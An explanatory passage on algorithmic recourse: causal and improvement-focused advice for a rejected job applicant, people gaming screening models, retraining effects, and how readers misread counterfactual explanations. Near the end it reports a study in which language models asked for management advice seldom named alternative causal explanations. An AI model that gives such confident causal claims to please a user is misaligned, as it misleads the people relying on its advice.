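If effort is the weighted sum of absolute changes, and code activity takes less effort per unit than training, the answer for Mia is $(-1, 1)$. Raising her code activity by 1 lifts her score to 0 and gets her an interview, but her skill stays the same. If effort is the sum of squared changes, the answer is $(-0.5, 0.5)$. This looks like two separate tasks, half a unit more training and half a unit more code activity, but the extra training would produce the extra code activity by itself.

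Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore search over actions instead of forms. Their method, causal recourse, uses a structural causal model to work out how an action $a$ changes the rest of the form. If $X^a$ is the form after the action and $t$ is the required chance of success, a general version is

$$\arg\min_{a} \; c(x, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big(D(X^a) = 1 \mid x\big) \geq t.$$

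Raising Mia's training by 0.5 also raises her code activity by 0.5, so her score reaches 0, and her skill rises by 0.5. But causal recourse doesn't require any gain in skill. If a unit of code activity takes less than half as much effort as a unit of training, its recommendation will also be to publish more code.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, replace the decision in the constraint with the outcome. Let $Q^a = 1$ mean that the person is qualified after the action:

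$$\arg\min_{a} \; c(x, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big(Q^a = 1 \mid x\big) \geq t$$

Publishing more code cannot satisfy this constraint, because it leaves Mia's chance of being qualified at 24%. Half a unit of training raises her chance to 50%, and about 1.4 units raise it to 90%.

| What Mia does | New form $(C, E)$ | Score | Expected skill | Chance of being qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
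| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 24% |
| Raises code activity by 1 | (−1, 1) | 0 | −0.5 | 24% |
| Raises training by 0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Raises training by 1.4 | (0.4, 1.4) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% |

These figures require the full equations. If the company knows only the arrows of the causal graph, and that there are no hidden common causes, König and colleagues instead use the effect among people who share the features that the action can't change. For Mia's training there are no such features, so the company has to treat her as an average person. She would then need 2.3 more units of training for a 90% chance. The individual calculation gives a lower figure because her code activity suggests she has more talent than most people with so little training.

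### Actions that change several features

Ignoring the links between features can lead to advice that requires larger changes than necessary. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a bank grants a loan if salary plus five times savings reaches 225,000 dollars. A customer earns 75,000 and has saved 25,000. The nearest accepted inputs have either 5,000 more in savings or 25,000 more in salary. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of 10,000 is enough, because it also adds 3,000 in savings and $85{,}000 + 5 \times 28{,}000 = 225{,}000$.

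The advice can also fail when changing one feature changes another. A team that wants a better rice harvest might find that a model predicts one for a higher field. But higher land is colder, and with the lower temperature the prediction may be the same as before. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing the listed features alone is guaranteed to produce the intended input only when those features affect no others.

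The type of action matters too. Someone who borrows money from family adds to their savings and can still save 30% of their salary, so the calculation should not assume that the loan replaces this regular saving. People can't set their credit score directly, but it may rise when their salary or savings do, so a method can include that rise in its calculation without recommending it as an action.

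On German credit records, Karimi and colleagues compared the two kinds of advice for 50 people whom a model had rated as risky. Actions based on the nearest input required 39% more change on average than causal recourse when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree, with each change measured relative to the feature's range. One 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years under the nearest-input advice, but with causal recourse he could apply a year later for 800 dollars less. The researchers estimated the causal equations by linear regression, and they didn't ask anyone how hard the changes would be.

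### Gaming and improvement

Gaming means changing the prediction without improving the outcome. König and colleagues give the example of a hospital that admits visitors if a model predicts a low risk of Covid. A visitor could take cough drops to suppress a symptom or get vaccinated to lower the actual risk. The first two methods may both recommend the cough drops.

König and colleagues argue that a company faces a dilemma when it gives applicants advice that improves their prediction but not their skill. If the company promises to honour the advice, it must interview people who it knows are probably unqualified. If it makes no promise, applicants may put in the work and get nothing. Advice that improves skill avoids this dilemma, because the improvement should raise any accurate network's prediction.

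The company could instead change the network so that gaming it doesn't help applicants, for example by dropping code activity from the form, but the predictions would be less accurate. König and colleagues prefer to keep the accurate network and change the advice. The company then no longer encourages applicants to game the network, but they still can, since they can find out for themselves that code activity counts.

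In one of their simulations, experience and education build programming skill, and skill raises a person's activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. The first two methods recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding commits (saved changes to code), and almost nobody who followed them became qualified. The improvement-focused advice was to get a degree or more experience. These results depend a lot on the effort the researchers assigned to each change, which was 5 for a unit of experience or education and 0.0001 for a commit. But commits do take little effort in practice, and software can generate them automatically.

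Improvement also gives some assurance of acceptance. Suppose a classifier returns the probability that someone is qualified and the company accepts scores above $t$. If there are no hidden common causes and the classifier is as accurate as possible, then after an action on a cause, the average score within a group of similar people equals their chance $\gamma$ of being qualified. Let $\eta$ be the share of them who get accepted. Accepted people score at most 1 and rejected people at most $t$, so $\gamma \leq \eta + (1 - \eta)\,t$, which gives

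$$\eta \geq \frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $t = 0.5$, at least 90% of the group gets accepted. To give a guarantee for one person, König and colleagues propose that the company judge returning applicants with a predictor that also uses their old form and the action they took.

### When the network changes for other reasons

Following advice takes time, and the company may retrain its network in the meantime. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) review earlier work on this problem in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. Kaivalya Rawal and colleagues (2020) found that recommendations can stop working when the data shift over time or from place to place. Emily Black and colleagues (2021) found that even retraining on the same data can invalidate the recommendations. Later researchers developed robust methods, which look for advice that still works if the model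 changes somewhat or if another training run produces a different model.

The shift described earlier, in which people publish code for more reasons unrelated to skill, shows what such methods can and can't do. The retrained network computes $0.75\,C + 0.25\,E$. If Mia has raised her code activity by 1, her score is −0.5, and the company rejects her again. If she has instead raised her training by 0.5, her score is −0.25, which is also too low. The advice took her only to the old threshold, so a small change in the network undid it. With 1.4 units of training, she would score 0.65 and get her interview.

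A robust method would recommend a change with a margin of this kind, but not necessarily a change in skill. Raising Mia's code activity by 3 would also be enough for both networks.

In their 2022 paper, König and colleagues tested advice on other models that were trained on the same data and about equally accurate. In a simulation where every input was a cause of the outcome, so that gaming was impossible, the original model accepted everyone who followed nearest-input advice or individualized causal recourse. The other models accepted about 60% of the people in the first group and about 70% in the second. Across the four simulations, switching models had almost no effect on the results of improvement-focused advice. This is probably in part because that advice aimed for a 75% to 95% chance of being qualified, which carries people well past the threshold.

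### When the advice changes the data

The advice can also change the network. If many applicants follow it and reapply, their new forms will be among the company's records when it retrains the network. König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if the best possible retrained model still accepts everyone who followed the advice and whom the original model would then have accepted. This has to hold whatever share of the records comes from people who acted on the advice.

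Suppose every rejected applicant publishes just enough code to score 0. The rejected applicants with $C = -1$ now all have the form $(-1, 1)$. Applicants with this form used to have an average skill of 0. The newcomers had all scored below 0, and publishing has not made them more skilled, so their average is about −1.1. A network flexible enough to learn this will reject everyone with this form, including the few who had it from the start.

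If the rejected applicants train instead, the form still predicts skill as it did before. Mia's form becomes $(-0.5, 0.5)$, and people who reach it through training have the same average skill, 0, as people who started there. Retraining the model therefore gives the company no reason to treat the two groups differently.

König and colleagues prove that advice is valid if, among people with the same new form, knowing who acted on advice wouldn't help to predict who is qualified. If there are no hidden common causes, only two things can break this condition:

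- The advice changes an effect variable, such as code activity.
- The original decision or the advice *depends on* an effect variable, even if the advice changes only causes.

König and colleagues' example illustrates the second, less obvious problem. Half of all applicants have a degree. Applicants' levels of autonomy are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the company can't see them. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and those without one are qualified if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but people without a degree are active only if they are qualified.

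A company that accepts people with at least a 50% chance of being qualified will accept those with a degree, who have a 55% chance. It will also accept people without a degree who are active on GitHub, because all of them are qualified. It rejects everyone else and advises them to get a degree.

But the rejected applicants all have an autonomy of at most 0.55. After getting a degree, they are qualified only if it is between 0.45 and 0.55, so their chance is $0.10 / 0.55 \approx 18\%$. Suppose they come to make up 20% of the applicants with a degree. The chance for the whole group falls to

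$$0.2 \times 0.18 + 0.8 \times 0.55 \approx 0.476,$$

and a retrained model rejects everyone with a degree. The new graduates have wasted their effort, and people who had a degree all along lose their interviews too.

The degree is a real cause of being qualified, so restricting advice to causes isn't always enough. The individual version of improvement-focused recourse would estimate that a degree gives these applicants only an 18% chance of being qualified, so with any reasonable target it would not recommend one. The version that uses only the causal graph could still recommend a degree, because 55% of people in general would be qualified if they had one.

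König and colleagues identify two situations in which advice about causes is safe even though the decision depends on effects. In one, the background conditions are drawn afresh before the next decision, as when a patient's mood depends on the day's weather. In the other, the background conditions persist, and the old and new forms give the same information about them. The applicant equations meet this condition, since $E - C$ equals $N_Y + N_E$ both before and after training. The degree example fails it, because GitHub activity gives information about autonomy only while a person has no degree.

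### How much acceptance falls

König and colleagues tested the three kinds of advice in five artificial settings and one based on records of college students' grades. Each setting had one cause and one effect of the outcome. They simulated rejected applicants following the advice, retrained the model on data in which a third of the records were post-advice, and compared the old and new models' acceptance rates.

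| Setting | Nearest input | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, noise added | −94 | −90 to −93 | 0 |
| Linear, noise multiplied | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, noise added | −88 | −87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, noise multiplied | −1 | −1 to −16 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College grades | −81 | −79 to −81 | 0 |

The figures are percentage-point changes in the acceptance rate, and the ranges cover the individual and graph-based versions of each causal method. With college grades, acceptance fell by about 80 points for the first two kinds of advice and did not change for the third. In the fourth setting, the advice made the same forms weaker evidence of a good outcome, but usually not enough to reverse the decision.

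The large drops are close to a worst case, because König and colleagues set the costs so that changing the effect was always more attractive, and every simulated applicant followed the advice. The students were simulated too. The researchers assumed a causal graph for the grades, fitted linear equations with normal noise, and generated the applicants from those. Their theory already guaranteed the zeros for the college setting and the first two artificial ones. The zeros in the other three settings are more informative because the theory doesn't cover them.

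### Retraining until nothing changes

If the company keeps retraining and applicants keep responding, the process may settle down. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, distinguish two goals. Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the data that arise once a model with weights $\theta$ is in use, and let $R$ be its average error:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_\theta R\big(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})\big), \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_\theta R\big(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)\big)$$

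A model is stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use returns the same model. A model is optimal if it has the lowest error after people have responded to it. In general, a model can be either one without being the other.

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, apply these ideas to advice. They assume a known linear causal model, a linear predictor with weights $w$, and advice that maximizes the predicted score minus a quadratic cost. The best action is then

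$$a^* = \frac{\kappa}{2}\,K^{-1} G\, w,$$

where $K$ contains the costs, $G$ describes how each action spreads to the other features, and $\kappa$ measures how strongly people respond. They prove that repeated retraining approaches a stable model if $\kappa$ is small enough.

For the applicants, we assume equal costs and $\kappa = 2$. The advice from the company's network is for everyone to add 1 unit of training and 0.5 units of code activity. Since training also leads to more code, code activity rises by 1.5 in total. Skill rises by 1, but scores rise by $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = 1.25$, so the network now overestimates everyone's skill by 0.25. If the network has an adjustable constant, retraining subtracts 0.25 and leaves both weights at 0.5. The advice stays the same, so the network is already stable. It is also optimal, because no linear predictor can have a mean squared error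 below 0.5 here, but its advice still includes publishing code that does not improve people's skill.

The predictor that Avasarala and colleagues define has no constant term, so retraining has to change its weights. In this example, they settle at about 0.42 for training and 0.47 for code activity. Training loses more weight than code activity, even though it is the only input that builds skill. An equilibrium therefore doesn't protect against gaming unless the company's objective rewards improvement.

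According to the paper's abstract, taking causal responses into account reduces the incentive to game. The experiments, on partly simulated loan data and on Taiwanese credit records, don't measure gaming directly. In them, stable models predicted better than a model that ignores people's responses, and the margin grew with $\kappa$. People's actions also depended on how hard each feature was to change. When features late in the causal order were easy to change, people changed those. Full retraining did not converge on the loan data for $\kappa$ of 5, 10 and 15, although it always converged on the Taiwanese data. The theorem guarantees convergence only for much smaller $\kappa$, below about $10^{-8}$.

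### What causal advice demands

Causal advice depends on the causal model being right. The company's records would look the same even if skilled people sought out training that did nothing for them. In that case, if Mia followed the advice to add half a unit of training, her code activity wouldn't change, her score would reach only −0.25, and she would gain neither skill nor an interview.

A hidden common cause can cause similar errors. Suppose ambition accounts for half of the association between training and skill. Half a unit of training then raises Mia's skill and code activity by only 0.25 each, and her score reaches −0.125 instead of the 0 the company promised. Karimi and colleagues point out that nearest-input advice also relies on a causal assumption, even though it uses no causal graph. It assumes that features don't affect one another or that people can hold them fixed without extra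 effort.

Even correct equations may not predict what happens to one person. The usual calculation keeps Mia's background conditions fixed, but her luck or her interest in publishing may change before she reapplies. If both of her noise terms were drawn afresh, half a unit of training would give her a 24% chance of an interview rather than guarantee one. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) model cases where some conditions persist and others change. With records of the same people before and after they acted, researchers can test the method's assumptions about this persistence and, if the test fails, learn the effects of advice directly. Most companies would probably have to start collecting such records.

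The cost $c$ is also uncertain. Beretta (2026) argues in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* that effort is subjective and that methods should account for how long actions take to have an effect. Half a unit of training might mean a year of evening classes, which some applicants could manage but those with two jobs could not. Budde and colleagues suggest asking people in advance which features they can't change and how difficult the others would be to change. They found that ignoring these limits can hide differences between social groups in how much effort the advice takes and how realistic it is.

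Applicants may have good reasons to prefer the easier advice. In König and colleagues' experiments, causal recourse took applicants less effort than improvement-focused recourse, because gaming the model is easier than getting a degree. If Mia can upload old coursework in a weekend and reapply before the company retrains, she gets her interview, and one applicant hardly affects the data. The company can't safely give thousands of people the same advice. It could put an expiry date on the advice, which would be fair to applicants but would still fill its interviews with people who are no better qualified. König and colleagues also accept that gaming may be justified when a model serves a morally questionable purpose.

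Improvement-focused advice leaves out information that a person may need to challenge a decision. König and colleagues describe someone who was refused entry to an event because a model associates their country of origin with a high risk of Covid. Telling this person to get vaccinated may be good advice, but it doesn't reveal that they would have been admitted if they had come from somewhere else. König and colleagues recommend also telling people what would have changed the model's decision.

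## Presenting the explanation so that it is not misread

Suppose the company writes to Mia: "Had you published more code, our system would have invited you to an interview." This is true, since one more unit would have been enough. But to understand the sentence, Mia has to picture herself publishing more code, and she can easily go on to picture herself as a better programmer. Similarly, a customer who reads "had you earned more, the system would have approved your loan" may conclude that higher earnings make people more reliable borrowers, although the bank has only described its network.

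People ordinarily use counterfactuals to think about causes. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, describe earlier research about a runner who took a painkiller that causes fatigue and then lost a race. People who knew of another painkiller without this side effect blamed the loss on the one the runner took. They blamed it less if the alternative also caused fatigue, because they could no longer imagine a better result. This reasoning is sensible for painkillers, since taking a different one would change how tired the runner felt. It can mislead people when the imagined change is to a number on a form, because that may change only the model's prediction.

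### The salary experiments

Tešić and Hahn asked 93 people to imagine that a friend, Tom, wanted to earn more. They randomly divided them into three groups:

- The control group (30 people) heard nothing about AI.
- The prediction group (31) learned that an AI system had used nine features to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000.
- The explanation group (32) also read a counterfactual for each feature, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

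Some of the features, such as an advanced degree or working in a particular sector, plausibly affect salary. Others, such as an office plant or a smart watch, seem irrelevant. Expensive clothes and a penthouse apartment are more likely to be effects of a high salary. The remaining features are sleep, expensive haircuts and frequent skiing trips.

For each feature, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect people who have it to earn more, and how confident they were. They also rated whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to raise his salary, which is a question about intervention rather than association.

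The explanation group was more willing to recommend acting on the features than the prediction group or the control group (p < .001 for both). The prediction alone made no significant difference to recommendations (p = .74). Expectations were higher in the prediction group than in the control group (p = .03), but the explanations did not raise them significantly further (p = .36). So the explanations seem to have changed what people thought Tom should do without changing how well they thought the features predicted salary.

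The groups did not differ significantly in their recommendations for the degree and the sector (p = .12). Most people already recommended these, so there was little room for an increase. The effect came from the other seven features, including the ones that would be useless to Tom.

It is less clear that the "if Tom had" wording was responsible, because the explanation group also learned that each feature could reverse the prediction by itself, while the researchers told the prediction group that it did not know how much each feature mattered. Another group that received the same information as importance scores would help to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the information.

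### A note about correlation

The second experiment repeated the three conditions, each with and without a note, using 271 participants in six groups. In the explanation condition, the note stated that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with salary need not cause it, and that the explanations were about those correlations. Participants read the note on a separate page and saw it again before the questions.

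Among people who read explanations, the note lowered recommendations (p = .01). With the note, their recommendations no longer differed significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction (p = .63). The note made no significant difference in the other two conditions.

However, the note did not remove all influence of the AI system. People who read both the explanations and the note still gave higher recommendations than either control group (p = .002 or less). In this experiment, unlike the first, hearing about the prediction was enough to raise recommendations. The note also lowered recommendations for almost every feature, which is a drawback when some of the features really are causes.

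The explanations had a small effect. Tešić and Hahn give an effect size of .03 for the first experiment, meaning that the groups accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings, and they describe the experiment as underpowered. The test also appears to have treated each person's nine ratings as independent, which makes p-values too small. The usual effect size formula for a rank test on three groups is $(H - 2)/(n - 3)$, where $H$ is the test statistic, here 27, and $n$ is the number of observations. This gives .03 if $n$ is 837, the total number of ratings, but .28 if $n$ is 93, the number of people. The second experiment provides some reassurance because explanations again raised recommendations over prediction alone, though the evidence was weaker (p = .02) and came from the same kind of test.

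All the participants were native English speakers in the UK or Ireland, recruited online, and about three quarters were women. They gave advice about an imaginary friend in a domain they knew well, and nobody had to act on it. Tešić and Hahn expect a larger effect in unfamiliar domains, where people's own beliefs are weaker, and perhaps a smaller one for explanations that combine several features. They tested neither prediction.

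### What readers add to an explanation

The second experiment seems to be the only direct replication so far. Later studies have mostly measured something other than beliefs about the world, but they help show how readers conclude more than an explanation supports.

*How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations* (Dai, 2025) reports 13 experiments with 2,756 people. In five of them, participants faced a risky choice, and an AI system proposed the option that most people don't choose. A counterfactual explanation led participants to switch to that option. Such explanations can therefore affect decisions, but the experiments don't show that they do so by changing causal beliefs. In two other experiments, explanations about how things could turn out differently in the future were as helpful for understanding an app as explanations about the past. Changing "had you published" to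 "if you publish" therefore probably won't make much difference to how well Mia understands the network, though we can't tell from Dai's result what she would believe about programming.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied how people misread the model itself. They trained a small network to score applications for a higher credit limit and interviewed nine people about explanations of its scores. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in the smallest successful change were the most important ones for the original score. Four read a feature's negative contribution as a sign of which way to change it. When participants saw several kinds of explanation side by side, they often used one to confirm their misreading of another.

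Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online. Each person saw either feature importance scores or curves of how one applicant's score changes with a single feature. Six of the ten test questions had no answer in the explanation, so the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the share of these questions that people got right:

| What people received | Importance scores | Curves |
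|---|---|---|
| The explanation and a brief description of it | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Also a chatbot that pointed out what the explanation could not answer | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Also a chatbot that did this and supplied an explanation that could | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The chatbots were not available during the test. People who had used one did better even on the questions that had answers, so they had not just become readier to choose "cannot tell". With importance scores, for example, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% to about 80% with either chatbot. Some of the gain may come from the extra five or six minutes they spent on the study. The extra time can't explain the difference between the two chatbots, since people spent about equally long with each.

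This suggests that a warning works better if the reader also gets an answer to the question they were trying to ask. Mia probably wants to know what would make her a stronger candidate, and a warning about correlation does not help her with that.

### Explanations written by language models

A company may have a language model write the letter. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes a common procedure in which a program ranks the features by their Shapley values and a language model turns the top ones into a story. It defines such a story as including cause-and-effect links between the inputs and the decision. Ben's interventional values of 1.0 for code activity and 0.5 for training might become "Ben scored well, mainly because he publishes a lot of code". This is a fair claim about his score, but a small change in wording would make it a claim about his skill.

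Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested how readily language models make such a change. Okumura gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, six business findings that did not establish a cause. In one, firms that adopted AI agents held fewer meetings, but they might have adopted the agents because they already wanted fewer meetings. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation. When asked for an academic analysis, each model was cautious in 92% to 100% of its responses. When asked for management advice, each was cautious in only 7% to 18%. Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge the matter. In the other five, where the user wanted a recommendation or help presenting one, 1 response in 200 was cautious.

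The prompts partly explain the contrast, because the academic one explicitly asked about causal relationships. Claude Opus 4.7 also did the scoring, although Okumura checked 50 of its scores by hand and agreed with 90%. Despite both problems, the results support a practical recommendation. After a one-sentence request to reconsider the advice from a causal perspective, 73% to 100% of responses were cautious, so a company that uses a language model should explicitly ask it to reconsider its advice in this way and check the result.

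Okumura measured what the models wrote but did not test what readers came to believe. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and most also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong, and did not make their judgments more accurate. Participants did not report causal beliefs, so the study can't show whether the explanations changed them.

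A company also cannot prevent misreading by showing people the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked readers which step in such a text had influenced a later one, and used counterfactual measurements to determine the right answer. Readers chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

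### Two letters to Mia

Here is a letter that the company should not send:

> We did not select you for an interview because you have published too little code. If you had published more, we would have selected you. We encourage you to publish more code before you apply again.

Nothing in it mentions a network. It leaves out that more training would also have been enough, and it turns a fact about the score into career advice. A better letter would be:

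> Our screening network gave your application a score of −0.5, and we interview everyone who scores at least 0. One more unit of either public code activity or training on your form, with the other unchanged, would have raised your score to 0. The network learned from our records of past applicants, in which people who had published more code tended to be more skilled, but the records do not show why. We are not claiming that publishing more code would make you a better programmer. We do think that more training would, but this is our own judgment about how people learn and does not come from the network. We may retrain the network before you apply again, so we cannot promise that either change would get you an interview.

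The letter puts the main entries of the claim template into ordinary language. Its counterfactuals are about the form instead of about Mia, a wording that Tešić and Hahn did not test. The letter includes the statement about training because a general warning about correlation could discourage Mia from the one change that would improve her skill. The company should include that statement only if it is prepared to defend the assumptions behind it.

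The letter could also include a small causal diagram, but there is little reason to rewrite the letter as a story. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring*, gave 240 people a causal diagram with either a plain description or a story containing the same facts, then asked them six questions about causes. In the main analysis, the odds of a correct answer were 1.55 times as high with the story, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 7.10, so the story could have helped a lot or made correct answers less likely. A second analysis gave an odds ratio of 1.89, with an interval from 1.02 to 3.48. When another 24 people could freely use the diagram, numbers and text, they relied on the first two for the overall structure and turned to the text when something was unclear.

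The company can test its letter before sending it to applicants. It could show each version to a random half of a group, then ask how strongly they would advise a friend who wants to become a better programmer to publish more code, and how strongly they would advise that friend to get more training. The better letter should lower the ratings for code and leave those for training unchanged.
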